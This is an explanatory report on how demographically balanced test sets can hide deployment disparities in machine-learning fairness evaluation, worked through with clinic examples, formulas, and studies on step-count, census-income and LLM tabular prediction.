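# Demographically balanced test sets and the bias they can hide in deployment

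## Test sets, groups and fairness measures

A machine-learning model that makes decisions about people can work better for one demographic group than for another. Developers and auditors check for this by running the model on a test set, a collection of examples with known right answers, and comparing the results by group. Many of them first balance the test set so that the groups are equal in size, have the same share of positive outcomes, or resemble each other in traits such as age. Balancing can change a model's fairness score, because the score depends on who is in the test set as well as on the model.

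In a hypothetical case, a clinic has a model that decides which patients should see a specialist about a sleep disorder. The clinic tests it on the records of 1,000 past patients, whose make-up matches that of the people it normally sees: 800 from group A, half of whom had the disorder, and 200 from group B, a fifth of whom had it. The model refers 45% of group A and 24% of group B. An auditor who objects to comparing a sicker group with a healthier one then removes 120 healthy group B patients at random, so that half of each group has the disorder. The model now refers about 45% of each group. The model is unchanged, but by one common measure of fairness, equal referral rates, it fails on the original records, which the clinic's future patients will resemble, and passes on the trimmed ones.

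Researchers make the same kind of adjustment to real data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a paper on how to measure gender bias in language models, scored one occupation-predicting model on its original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. One version dropped surplus examples and the other repeated scarce ones, which are both forms of resampling. Reweighting has a similar effect, but it counts some examples more heavily than others instead of adding or removing any.

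### Test sets and benchmarks

Most test sets begin as part of a larger collection. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate the usual practice with a loan-approval model and 1,000 examples. The developers train the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of it, and hold back 300 as the test set. They don't use those 300 until the end, so the score reflects how the model performs on people whose data was not used to develop it. A test set split off at random inherits the make-up of the whole collection, so any group the collectors missed is also missing from the test set.

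A benchmark usually comes from outside the project. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adopts Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark as test datasets and performance metrics that a research community chooses as a shared framework for comparing models. Sharing makes a benchmark useful, but it is also why the test data may not resemble any particular clinic's patients.

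Suresh and Guttag call the people a model is used on after deployment the "use population", and warn that they are not guaranteed to resemble the people in the developers' data. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "target population" instead. In this report, the target population means the people a model is meant to work on, with their real mix of groups and outcomes.

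### From four counts to fairness measures

When a model makes a yes-or-no prediction, each person in the test set falls into one of four cells in a two-by-two table, depending on what the model predicted and what was true. The clinic's original 1,000 records give one such table for each group.

| | Group A, has disorder | Group A, healthy | Group B, has disorder | Group B, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
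| Model refers | 320 | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| Model does not refer | 80 | 360 | 8 | 144 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 40 | 160 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, here 400 of 800 (50%) in group A and 40 of 200 (20%) in group B. Medical papers call it prevalence. The selection rate is the share of a group for whom the model predicts the positive outcome, here 360 of 800 (45%) in group A and 48 of 200 (24%) in group B.

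The true positive rate is the share of people with the disorder whom the model refers, and it is 80% in both groups (320 of 400, and 32 of 40). The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model refers, and it is 10% in both groups (40 of 400, and 16 of 160).

The positive predictive value is the share of referrals that are correct. It is 320 of 360, or 89%, in group A and 32 of 48, or 67%, in group B, so a third of the people referred from group B did not need the referral.

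Overall accuracy across the 1,000 records is 86%, which shows none of this. Disaggregated evaluation therefore reports performance separately for each group.

Most group fairness measures demand that one or two of these rates be equal across groups. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, set out the main ones:

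- Demographic parity of predictions requires equal selection rates. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B), where Ŷ is the prediction. The clinic's model fails, at 45% against 24%.
- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The model passes.
- True positive rate parity, also known as equal opportunity, drops the condition on false positives. The model passes this too. Since the miss rate is one minus the true positive rate, false negative rate parity is the same requirement.
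- Positive predictive value parity requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in each group. The model fails, at 89% against 67%.

Which of these measures matters most depends on whom an error harms. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), whose motivating example is healthcare, stresses false negative rate parity, because unequal miss rates can perpetuate existing gaps in health. A clinic with few specialist appointments might worry more about false positives, which lead to wasted referrals.

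Nor can a model always satisfy several measures together. Leslie and colleagues warn that equalised odds can clash with parity of positive predictive value, and a short piece of algebra shows where the clash comes from. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. Then

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × (p / (1 − p)).

In group A the right-hand side is 8 × 1 = 8, or eight correct referrals for each mistaken one. In group B it is 8 × 0.25 = 2. If the groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their predictive values must differ as long as the model makes some false positives.

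### Parity of labels and parity of predictions

Researchers often express a gap between groups as a disparate impact ratio, one group's rate divided by the other's, with 1 meaning parity. Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", a ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 is acceptable, though Yfantidou and colleagues note that the acceptable range depends on context. The ratio of selection rates for the clinic's model is 0.24 / 0.45, or 0.53.

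The same formula can be applied to the true outcomes, before any model is involved, where the ratio is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40. Yfantidou and colleagues define the ratio for both uses, but many papers use only one. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026), a study of software that detects the phrase that wakes a voice assistant, computes disparate impact on the labels, which mark whether a recording actually contains the phrase. *Reweighting is not Harmless* defines demographic parity on the predictions.

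The phrase "demographic parity" is ambiguous on its own, which matters in testing. It can mean parity of labels in the test set, which whoever builds the set can produce by choosing which records to keep, or parity of a model's predictions for a given set of people. The clinic's auditor produced parity of labels and got parity of predictions as a by-product. Yfantidou and colleagues built a test of step-count predictions around this distinction, comparing a random test set with a subset whose ratio of base rates was exactly 1.

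A perfect model would refer only the patients who have the disorder, and all of them. Its selection rates would therefore equal the base rates, 50% and 20%, and its ratio would be 0.40, which is further from parity than the flawed model's ratio. Demographic parity of predictions is thus a misleading test of correctness wherever base rates differ. It also cannot be used to determine whether the base rates ought to differ.

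### What a "balanced" test set balances

The word "balanced" covers at least three different operations.

A group-balanced test set has equal numbers of examples from each group. The clinic could build one by drawing 200 patients at random from group A to match its 200 from group B. The base rates would stay near 50% and 20%, and the gap in referrals would also remain, because one group's rates don't depend on the other's size. Similarly, Yfantidou and colleagues point out that a dataset can be half male and half female even when the men in it are active and the women are inactive.

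An outcome-balanced test set has the same base rate in every group, so its labels satisfy demographic parity. The auditor's trimmed set is outcome-balanced, but it holds 800 people from group A and 80 from group B, which makes it less balanced in size than the set it replaced.

Matching controls for other traits that affect how hard the task is. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) examined photographic test sets that their makers had presented as fair or balanced. Two of them, DemogPairs and BFW, equalise the number of people across race and gender groups but do not control head pose, brightness and image quality, which Wu and Bowyer argue a fair comparison must do. Their own test set, BA-test, keeps only good-quality photographs in which the head is within 20 degrees of facing the camera and the lighting falls in a middle range. By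 their standard, BA-test is better balanced than the other two, although they did not equalise its group sizes and it has 45,642 images of 3,631 White men and 6,190 images of 188 Black women.

Some procedures balance both group size and outcome. *Choose Your Lenses* equalised the number of women and men within every occupation, which gives both groups the same size and the same rate of each outcome. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022) considered the same method for a dataset on adult incomes but rejected it. In the clinic example, this method could take 40 patients with the disorder and 160 without it from each group, giving two groups of 200 with a base rate of 20%. A useless model that refers nobody would then have 80% accuracy and equal selection rates. The 2022 paper's alternative is to make every combination of group and outcome the same size. For the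 clinic, that means 40 patients in each of the four combinations, which lowers the useless model's accuracy to 50%. Both test sets can be called "balanced", but neither has the clinic's mix of patients.

### Evaluation bias and deployment disparity

Suresh and Guttag wrote their framework because "the data is biased" is too vague a diagnosis to act on. They describe a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women, and who fixes it by adding records of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring model and gets nowhere, because the human ratings that the model learned from were themselves skewed. The framework divides the sources of harm by the stage at which they enter:

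- Historical bias lies in the world itself, and even perfect data will carry it.
- Representation bias comes from data that under-represent part of the population.
- Measurement bias comes from features or labels that are poor stand-ins for the thing of interest, as when a diagnosis stands in for an illness that doctors miss more often in some groups.
- Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones.
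- Learning bias comes from modelling choices that widen gaps in performance.
- Evaluation bias comes from benchmark data that do not represent the use population.
- Deployment bias comes from using a model for something other than the problem it was built to solve.

Evaluation bias is the most relevant kind for balanced test sets. Suresh and Guttag give the example of face-image benchmarks that contained too few dark-skinned women to reveal the failures later exposed by the Gender Shades audit. Balancing a test set can also produce evaluation bias. If base rates differ between groups in the target population, an outcome-balanced test set misrepresents that population by design, and its selection rates can mislead even though its true and false positive rates may be sound. Suresh and Guttag recommend better samples and a wider range of metrics on finer subgroups.

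Measurement bias complicates both remedies. If doctors miss cases of the sleep disorder in group B, the recorded base rate of 20% is too low, and a test set that matches the clinic's records will contain the same error.

Deployment bias is easy to confuse with deployment disparity, which is a difference between groups in predictions, errors or harm when a model is used on its target population. Suresh and Guttag's example of deployment bias is a tool that predicts reoffending but ends up being used to help set the length of sentences. The clinic's model doesn't have deployment bias, because it is used for the job and the patients it was built for. But it refers 45% of one group and 24% of the other, a deployment disparity that the auditor's test set hid.

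### Covering a population and reflecting it

Asking for a "representative" test set does not fully specify which people should be in it. In 1979, the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller found six different uses of "representative sample", one of them an assertion with no reasoning behind it. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) builds on their work and distinguishes reflection from coverage. A sample reflects a population if it contains every group in its true proportion, and covers the population if it includes all the relevant groups in any proportions.

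Dataset builders appeal to coverage far more often than to the idea of a miniature. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and found coverage in 66 and the miniature in 15.

Reflection and coverage also need different measures. To check reflection, one compares the sample's distribution with the population's. For coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest diversity measures such as Shannon entropy, −Σ s log s, where s is each group's share of the sample. Using natural logarithms, the clinic's 80–20 mix has an entropy of 0.50. A 50–50 mix has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two groups, so a group-balanced test set maximizes coverage by this measure.

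The clinic's original records reflect its patients, but they include only 40 people from group B with the disorder, so the estimated true positive rate for that group is imprecise. Adding more such people would make the estimate more precise, but the test set would no longer match the clinic's patient proportions. Survey researchers have long used weights to deal with this problem. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts whose data came from a survey that deliberately oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the answers to match the civilian population of the United States.

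## Giving every group the same rate of positive outcomes

The clinic's auditor equalized the two groups' referral rates without changing the model. This was possible because a selection rate depends both on how the model treats people with and without the disorder and on how many of each are in the test set.

Suppose a share p of a group has the disorder. The model refers a fraction TPR of those people, which contributes TPR × p to the group's referrals. The other 1 − p are healthy, and the model refers a fraction FPR of them. Adding the two contributions gives

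selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Rebalancing the outcomes changes p. If the auditor drops or reweights records at random within each group and outcome, TPR and FPR stay the same, apart from sampling noise.

### The same model on two mixes

A second hypothetical clinic sees 1,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, with base rates of 0.50 and 0.25. Its model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups. The selection rate is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.45 in group A and 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.275 in group B. The disparate impact ratio is therefore 0.61, below the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8.

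If both base rates are set to 0.375, the rate among all 2,000 patients, both selection rates become 0.3625 and their ratio is 1.00. The balanced test set correctly shows that the model predicts equally well for both groups, but it hides the difference in referrals. The clinic will still refer 450 of every 1,000 people from group A and 275 of every 1,000 from group B.

Suppose instead that the model works less well for group B, with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05. On the real mix, group B's selection rate falls to 0.1875 and the ratio to 0.42. Setting both base rates to 0.375 raises the ratio to 0.71 without changing the error rates. The model still misses 40% of the sick people in group B and 20% of those in group A, and their false positive rates still differ by five points.

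The gap in selection rates can be split into a part due to base rates and a part due to errors:

gap = (TPR_A − FPR_A)(p_A − p_B) + (TPR_A − TPR_B) p_B + (FPR_A − FPR_B)(1 − p_B).

For this model, the first term is 17.5 percentage points and the two error terms are 5 and 3.75, for a total gap of 26.25. Two-thirds of the gap comes from the difference in base rates. Balancing the outcomes sets the first term to zero for any model, and here it leaves a gap of 10.6 points that comes entirely from unequal errors.

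The apparent size of the remaining disparity depends on the common base rate, which the auditor chooses, so two auditors can balance the same records correctly and report different ratios. With both groups at 0.25 the ratio is 0.68, and at 0.50 it is 0.72. For a very rare disorder it would approach 0.50, because nearly all referrals would be false positives, and group B gets half as many of those.

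Balancing can also expose a problem. If a model refers 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy people in group B, while group A's rates stay at 80% and 10%, it refers 45% of each group on the real mix. The ratio is 1.00 because the extra referrals of healthy people in group B make up for that group's lower base rate. Balancing both base rates at 0.375 raises the ratio to 1.45. Someone who looked only at referral rates in the real population would miss that healthy people in group B are three times as likely to be referred as healthy people in group A.

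### Weights that produce parity

An auditor doesn't have to discard records to equalise base rates. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed giving each record a weight that depends only on its group a and its outcome y:

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y).

The weight's numerator is the share of records that would have a given combination of group and outcome if the two were independent, and its denominator is the share that actually have it. Holistic AI's software documentation defines the same weight as expected probability divided by observed probability. Combinations that are rarer than independence would imply get a weight above 1, and those that are more common get a weight below 1.

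For the second clinic, the weights are as follows.

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, has disorder | 500 | 0.75 | 375 |
| Group A, healthy | 500 | 1.25 | 625 |
| Group B, has disorder | 250 | 1.50 | 375 |
| Group B, healthy | 750 | 0.83 | 625 |

Each group still counts for 1,000 patients and the overall base rate is still 0.375, so the weights change only the link between group and outcome. Trimming both groups to that rate would remove 200 sick patients from group A and about 333 healthy ones from group B, leaving 1,467 of the 2,000 records.

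Kamiran and Calders designed the weights for training a model, and they stress that they always evaluated their models on unmodified test data. They wanted a model that would discriminate less when applied to new people, and reweighting the test set would have removed part of the discrimination they were trying to measure.

Reweighting the records would also have hidden how much accuracy is lost by closing the gap in selection rates. Kamiran and Calders prove that when a perfect model is altered to narrow this gap, each point of narrowing lowers accuracy by at least one point multiplied by the smaller group's share of the data. At the second clinic, that share is one half. A perfect model would refer 50% of group A and 25% of group B, so closing the 25-point gap would lower accuracy by at least 12.5 points, for instance by referring 250 healthy people from group B. On the reweighted records,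 the perfect model already has equal selection rates, so accuracy and parity don't conflict.

For learning methods that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders offer two ways of resampling. Uniform sampling duplicates or drops records at random within each combination of group and outcome. Preferential sampling duplicates or drops borderline cases first, as ranked by a scoring model. The choice hardly affects the base rates, but it matters a great deal if the procedure is used to build a test set. Uniform sampling leaves the true and false positive rates unchanged on average, while preferential sampling can shift them because it changes how many borderline cases each group contributes.

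### Which measures move

The table applies the formula to the second clinic's less even model, which has a true positive rate of 0.6 in group B. The calculation assumes the auditor draws cases at random within each group and outcome.

| Measure | A, real mix | B, real mix | A, balanced | B, balanced | Moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | Yes, by design |
| Selection rate | 45% | 18.8% | 36.3% | 25.6% | Yes |
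| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | No |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% | No |
| Mean accuracy on sick and healthy | 85% | 77.5% | 85% | 77.5% | No |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 81.9% | Yes |
| Positive predictive value | 88.9% | 80% | 82.8% | 87.8% | Yes |
| Negative predictive value | 81.8% | 87.7% | 88.2% | 79.8% | Yes |

Balancing a test set by outcome doesn't change the rates that equalised odds and equal opportunity compare, so the test set can measure both fairly. However, it changes each group's rate of positive predictions, which demographic parity compares.

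The group that scores higher on accuracy and the two predictive values changes between the real mix and the balanced records. On the real mix, the model seems slightly more accurate for group B, because most of group B is healthy and the model is good at recognising healthy people. On the balanced records, its accuracy is more than four points lower for group B than for the other group. The balanced comparison is the better guide to how well the model tells sick people from healthy ones. For a group B patient who has just been referred, the useful number is the positive predictive value of 80% from the real mix, and the balanced figure of 87.8% is too optimistic.

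Many models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and here too some performance measures depend on the base rate while others do not. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *meval* (2025), a paper on a toolbox for comparing performance across subgroups, points out that AUROC within a group does not depend on the base rate. Precision-recall curves do, which makes them a poor way to compare groups with different base rates. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, also depends on the base rate. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) uses test data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but weights them back to the original rate (4.87% for stroke) before assessing calibration.

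The "no" entries apply to the rates within each group. A true positive rate pooled over the whole test set can still change, because balancing changes each group's share of the positive cases. At the second clinic, group B makes up a third of the sick patients in the real mix and half in the balanced one, so the pooled rate falls from 73% to 70% even though neither group's rate changes.

### The MyHeart Counts experiment

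The best-known direct comparison of a random and an outcome-balanced test set uses step counts from MyHeart Counts, a US study of cardiovascular health run through a phone app. Of its roughly 50,000 participants, 4,920 shared basic activity data. Yfantidou and colleagues combined these data with participants' survey answers about gender, ethnicity, age, body mass index, heart conditions, hypertension, joint problems and diabetes. For each trait, they divided people into a majority and a minority group.

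The dataset came without a prediction task, so they chose one that a fitness app might need. The model uses a person's hourly step counts over 48 hours to predict how active that person will be the next day, and the app can then set a goal to match. The positive outcome is high activity. A positive label means that the person was highly active, and a positive prediction means that the model assigned a high goal.

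People with diabetes, people with joint problems and non-white participants had clearly lower rates of high activity than their counterparts. The differences for women and people with an unhealthy weight were borderline. Age, hypertension and heart conditions made no significant difference.

Yfantidou and colleagues compared several models:

- The "unaware" model saw only the 48 step counts. It was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which had done best of six approaches in earlier work on the same data, with an average error of 1,087 steps.
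- The "aware" model also received the eight personal traits.
- The personalised models started from the network trained on everyone. Yfantidou and colleagues then froze all but its last layer and tuned that layer separately on the majority and the minority group for each trait.

They also tried two other neural network designs in place of the LSTM, and the disparate impact ratios differed from the unaware model's by no more than 2%.

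Leaving out the personal traits did not remove the disparities, because step patterns carry information about gender, age and weight. Personalisation increased the disparities for every trait, with race a borderline exception. The most extreme case was diabetes, where the personalised model gave diabetics only low goals, even if they were active.

Yfantidou and colleagues plotted each model's disparate impact ratio on their random test set, which they called "realistic", and on its subset with equal base rates, which they called "ideal". The ratios were consistently closer to 1 on the ideal set. They concluded that an ideal-world benchmark was "hiding" the imperfections of a model that had inherited or amplified the biases in its data.

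### How much of the improvement is arithmetic

If Yfantidou and colleagues drew the ideal subset at random within each group and outcome, the model's error rates were the same on both sets, and all of the improvement came from the change in base rates. Even a model that predicted every person's activity perfectly would have shown a disparity on the realistic set and none on the ideal one. So the change in the ratio is not by itself evidence of an imperfection, at least if an imperfection means predicting less well for one group.

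The ideal set also did not remove the effect of unequal errors. When base rates are equal, only unequal errors can cause a gap in selection rates, so any gap that remained on the ideal set came from them. The ideal set is better described as hiding a disparity in deployment, where app users with diabetes would have received fewer high goals than other users. Yfantidou and colleagues count that disparity as bias because they assume that all groups are equally able to be active, which would make parity the right ideal. Other researchers dispute such assumptions.

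Yfantidou and colleagues used the disparate impact ratio, which combines the effects of model errors and of different outcome rates in the labels. True and false positive rates for each group would have shown how much of the realistic set's disparity came from errors. Comparing the models' ratios with those in the data can still reveal unequal errors. When a model has the same error rates in both groups, its false positives bring the selection rates closer together, so its ratio should be at least as close to 1 as the labels' ratio. At the second clinic, for example, the labels have a ratio of 0.50 and the model with equal error rates has 0.61. A model whose ratio is further below 1 than the labels' must therefore have different error rates in the two groups. This happened for hypertension, where the data had seemed unbiased, and an outcome-balanced test set should still have shown most of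 that disparity.

Yfantidou and colleagues found a similar result in a second dataset in the same paper, MIMIC-III, which holds the records of more than 38,000 intensive-care patients. The task was to predict death in hospital. The base rate of death was equal across groups, much as in an ideal test set, but this did not hide the disparities that the models produced for patients who were female, elderly, uninsured or not English-speaking.

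The personalised model's failure on diabetics would have been just as visible. If the model gives every diabetic a low goal, its true and false positive rates for them are both zero. The selection rate is then 0 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is zero for any base rate p, and so is the disparate impact ratio. Balancing would also make the failure more obvious in the model's accuracy. If a quarter of diabetics are highly active, a model that gives them all low goals is right 75% of the time, which may look respectable. If balancing raises the share of highly active diabetics to 37.5%, accuracy drops to 62.5%.

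A milder version of the same failure could go undetected. Suppose the base rate of being active is 0.50 for non-diabetics and 0.25 for diabetics. Suppose also that the model gives high goals to 80% of active non-diabetics and 70% of active diabetics, and to 10% of inactive non-diabetics and 8% of inactive diabetics. On the real mix, the ratio of the diabetics' high-goal rate to the non-diabetics' is 0.52. At a common base rate of 0.375 it is 0.86, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though active diabetics are one and a half times as likely as active non-diabetics to get a goal that is too low.

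Balancing a subset on one trait also doesn't balance it on others. Yfantidou and colleagues found that the unaware model's disparities widened for people in two minority groups at once, with some of the largest gaps among diabetics who also had a heart condition or were 65 or older. Diabetics as a whole can be as active as everyone else in a subset even when older diabetics are less active than younger ones.

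The realistic test set is a random sample of the data, so it represents the people who joined the study, but not the country's population or necessarily the future users of a fitness app. MyHeart Counts has about 0.2 women for every man, whereas the United States has about one. Having so few women makes their selection rate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the rate depends only on the women in the sample. A more serious worry is that women who join such a study may differ from those who don't.

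The labels may also be inaccurate. Phones miss the steps people take without them, and watches count more accurately. In the MyHeart Counts data, 46% of men had at least one reading from a watch, compared with 28% of women. Some of the recorded difference in activity between women and men may therefore come from the devices they used. An outcome-balanced subset equalises the recorded rates but could leave the true rates unequal.

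### A similar comparison on income data

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, which studied methods for making language models fairer when they predict outcomes from tables of personal data. These methods turn a person's record into a sentence and put it in a prompt, usually with a few solved examples chosen to reduce bias. Earlier papers had reported good results, but Li and colleagues found the methods less fair and less accurate than conventional machine learning. They noticed that the earlier papers had used test sets with equal proportions of each demographic group and each outcome.

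To see whether this mattered, they ran the same methods on two kinds of test set from Adult, a widely used dataset of American census records in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each test set had 512 records, either balanced by group and outcome or drawn at random. They repeated the comparison three times, for sex and for race.

The gap in selection rates was 138.4% larger with the random sets than with the balanced sets, averaged over eight methods. The gap in true positive rates was 49.7% larger, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates was 36.2% larger. The balanced sets had a statistically significant advantage in four of the six comparisons.

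The formula predicts the first of these increases. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* gives Adult's base rates as 30% for men and 11% for women. In Li and colleagues' main results for sex, the methods' average recall over the two income classes is 0.716, which implies a difference of about 0.43 between true and false positive rates. Multiplying that by the 19-point gap in base rates gives about 8 points, roughly half of the methods' 15-point gap in selection rates. Equalizing the base rates would remove those 8 points, and restoring the original rates would then roughly double the remaining gap. On this estimate, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the 138% increase.

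The other two increases are harder to explain, because error rates should not change with the mix of groups. Li and colleagues say that the balanced setting removes demographic skew and makes disparities appear smaller. Small samples probably account for much of these two increases. Women make up about a third of Adult, so a random set of 512 contains only about 19 women with high incomes, compared with 128 in a set divided equally among the four combinations of sex and income. Li and colleagues also report gaps as absolute values, which chance can push up but never below zero. If a model's true positive rate were exactly 70% for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about nine points on the random sets and five on the balanced ones.

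The smaller gap in error rates on the balanced sets may well be the more accurate one, because it is based on more high-earning women, but the smaller gap in selection rates is an artefact of the mix. A single label such as "fairness improved by 36% to 138%" combines the two.

### When positive outcomes are scarce

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) examined how six measures behave as the share of positive cases and the relative size of the groups change. They concluded that equal opportunity and parity of positive predictive values are more sensitive to the share of positives than equality of accuracy is. Sampling noise also explains this result, which seems to contradict the table of measures because a model's true positive rate does not depend on the base rate, while its accuracy usually does.

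The two claims are about different things. Brzezinski and colleagues generated every possible result for a test set of 56 people in two groups, rather than following one model across several test sets. They treated each of the 553,270,671 combinations of correct and incorrect predictions as equally likely and looked at how often each measure took each value. A measure counted as sensitive if this distribution changed with the mix.

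| Property | Equal accuracy; equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates; equal false positive rates | Equal positive predictive values; equal negative predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution for any share of positives | No | No | No |
| Same distribution for any relative group size | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Many distinct values on any mix | Yes | No | No |
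| Treats the two groups symmetrically | Yes | Yes | No |
| Near-constant chance of a perfect score | Yes | No | No |

The true positive rate is a coarse measure when there are few positive cases. At the most extreme mix in the study, only two of the 56 people are positive. If each group has one of them, each group's true positive rate is either 0 or 1. The gap can then only be 0, 1 or −1, and a perfect score becomes likely by luck. If both are in one group, the other group has no true positive rate. Accuracy and selection rates use everyone in the group, so they can still take many values however rare the outcome is.

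Brzezinski and colleagues then trained six common types of classifier on samples of 1,100 records from Adult, varying the share of high earners from 1% to 99% with equal numbers of women and men. They trained on two-thirds of each sample, tested on the rest and repeated this 50 times. Gaps between the sexes in accuracy and selection rates were the most stable. Gaps in true positive rates became erratic when high earners were rare, and gaps in predictive values were more erratic still. Erratic results are unsurprising at 1%, where a test set of about 363 people has about four high earners, or two of each sex.

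Brzezinski and colleagues kept the share of high earners the same for women and men in all of these samples, which made them outcome-balanced. This removed the usual reason for selection rates to differ, so the stability of demographic parity in their experiment does not show how it behaves when the groups' base rates diverge. They also retrained the classifiers for every mix, so the variation comes partly from the models and partly from the measures. They acknowledge that a test set as small as 56 may exaggerate how often perfect and undefined scores occur.

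The common base rate chosen for an outcome-balanced test set affects how precisely the set can measure true positive rates. If the auditor at the second clinic removes sick patients from group A to match group B's base rate, the estimate of group A's true positive rate becomes less certain. If the base rates had been 2% and 1%, removing those patients could make the one comparison that remains valid after balancing too noisy to use.

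### A model that gives everyone the same answer

Equal selection rates and equal error rates are both attractive, and the formula shows when a model can have the two together. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates is

(TPR − FPR)(p_A − p_B).

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the latter case the model is as likely to refer a healthy person as a sick one, so its predictions carry no information about the disorder.

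*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same condition and describes the conflict as a kind of base-rate fallacy. The paper advises anyone assessing a model to check whether base rates differ among the people it will be applied to, and suggests removing such differences in society by tackling their causes. An outcome-balanced test set removes the differences only from the test data.

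*Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2017) presents a related theorem about classifiers that advise human decision-makers. For a yes-or-no outcome, a classifier can treat groups alike and also lead a rational person who relies on it to make fair decisions only if the groups' base rates are close or the classifier can distinguish the two outcomes perfectly. An auditor who equalises the base rates in a test set satisfies the first condition, so a model can treat groups alike and lead to fair decisions in testing but be unable to do both in deployment, where the base rates may differ.

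A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies both kinds of parity but is useless. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) calls such predictors trivial and treats the accuracy of the best of them as the minimum that a trained model should beat. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) gives an example with two groups whose rates of favourable outcomes are 0.50 and 0.36. A logistic regression model fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds at every threshold between 0 and 1. It satisfies all three only at thresholds of exactly 0 and 1, where it gives everyone the same prediction and its error, averaged over the two outcomes, is 50%, no better than random guessing.

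A model that refers nobody has a selection rate, a true positive rate and a false positive rate of zero in every group, whether or not the test set is balanced. But balancing removes the differences in other measures that could reveal the problem. At the second clinic, this model has an accuracy of 50% for group A and 75% for group B, a gap that would prompt questions. When the test set is balanced so that both groups have a base rate of 37.5%, its accuracy is 62.5% for each. A model that refers everyone has positive predictive values of 50% for group A and 25% for group B on the real mix, but 37.5% for both after balancing.

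Because of this problem, *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* rejects balancing Adult to have equal numbers of women and men in each income class. A constant classifier would have been about as accurate on that data as ordinary models while being "perfectly fair by construction". Trimming the men's records to match the number of women's in each class leaves 11% of both groups with high incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is 89% accurate. The paper notes that models trained on the full data reach only about 85%.

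The constant model still gets perfect fairness scores on the four equal combinations that they chose instead, so the only protection is to read accuracy alongside those scores. The fix also sets both base rates to 50%, which is further from the real 30% and 11% than the set they rejected, so selection rates measured on it are an even poorer guide to the predictions that women and men would actually receive.

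## Giving every group the same number of examples

Making the groups in a test set equal in size changes less than giving them equal base rates. The rates measured for one group don't depend on the other group's size, so equal sizes change only the overall score and how precisely a tester can measure each group.

### Overall scores as weighted means

Overall accuracy is the mean of the groups' accuracies, each weighted by the group's share s of the test set:

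overall accuracy = s_A × accuracy_A + s_B × accuracy_B.

Suppose a model is right for 97% of group A and 70% of group B. On a test set that is 90% group A, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 70 = 94.3%. On a 50–50 set it is 83.5%. The first figure barely reflects the model's low accuracy on group B. A model that was wrong about every member of group B would still score 87.3% on the 90–10 set.

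The weights also affect which model a developer picks. A rival model with 98% accuracy for group A and 62% for group B narrowly wins on the 90–10 set, with 94.4%, but clearly loses on the 50–50 set, with 80%. It wins on the 90–10 set because one extra point for group A there offsets a loss of up to nine points for group B.

If nine in ten future users belong to group A, though, 94.3% is the right estimate of the model's overall accuracy. The 83.5% from the balanced test set would apply only if the groups were equally common among users. Disaggregated evaluation reports accuracy separately for each group, giving 97% and 70% on either test set, and anyone who knows the mix of users can calculate the overall figure from those. Equal group sizes therefore make the overall score more useful mainly where people rank models by a single number.

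### Precision for small groups

The better argument for equal sizes is precision. An error rate measured on a sample differs from the true rate by chance, and the standard error gives the typical size of that difference. For a true error rate e and n independent people, it is

standard error = √(e(1 − e) / n).

When the measured error rate is 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 people and about 1 point with 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so it runs from about 4% to 16% with 100 people and from about 8% to 12% with 1,000.

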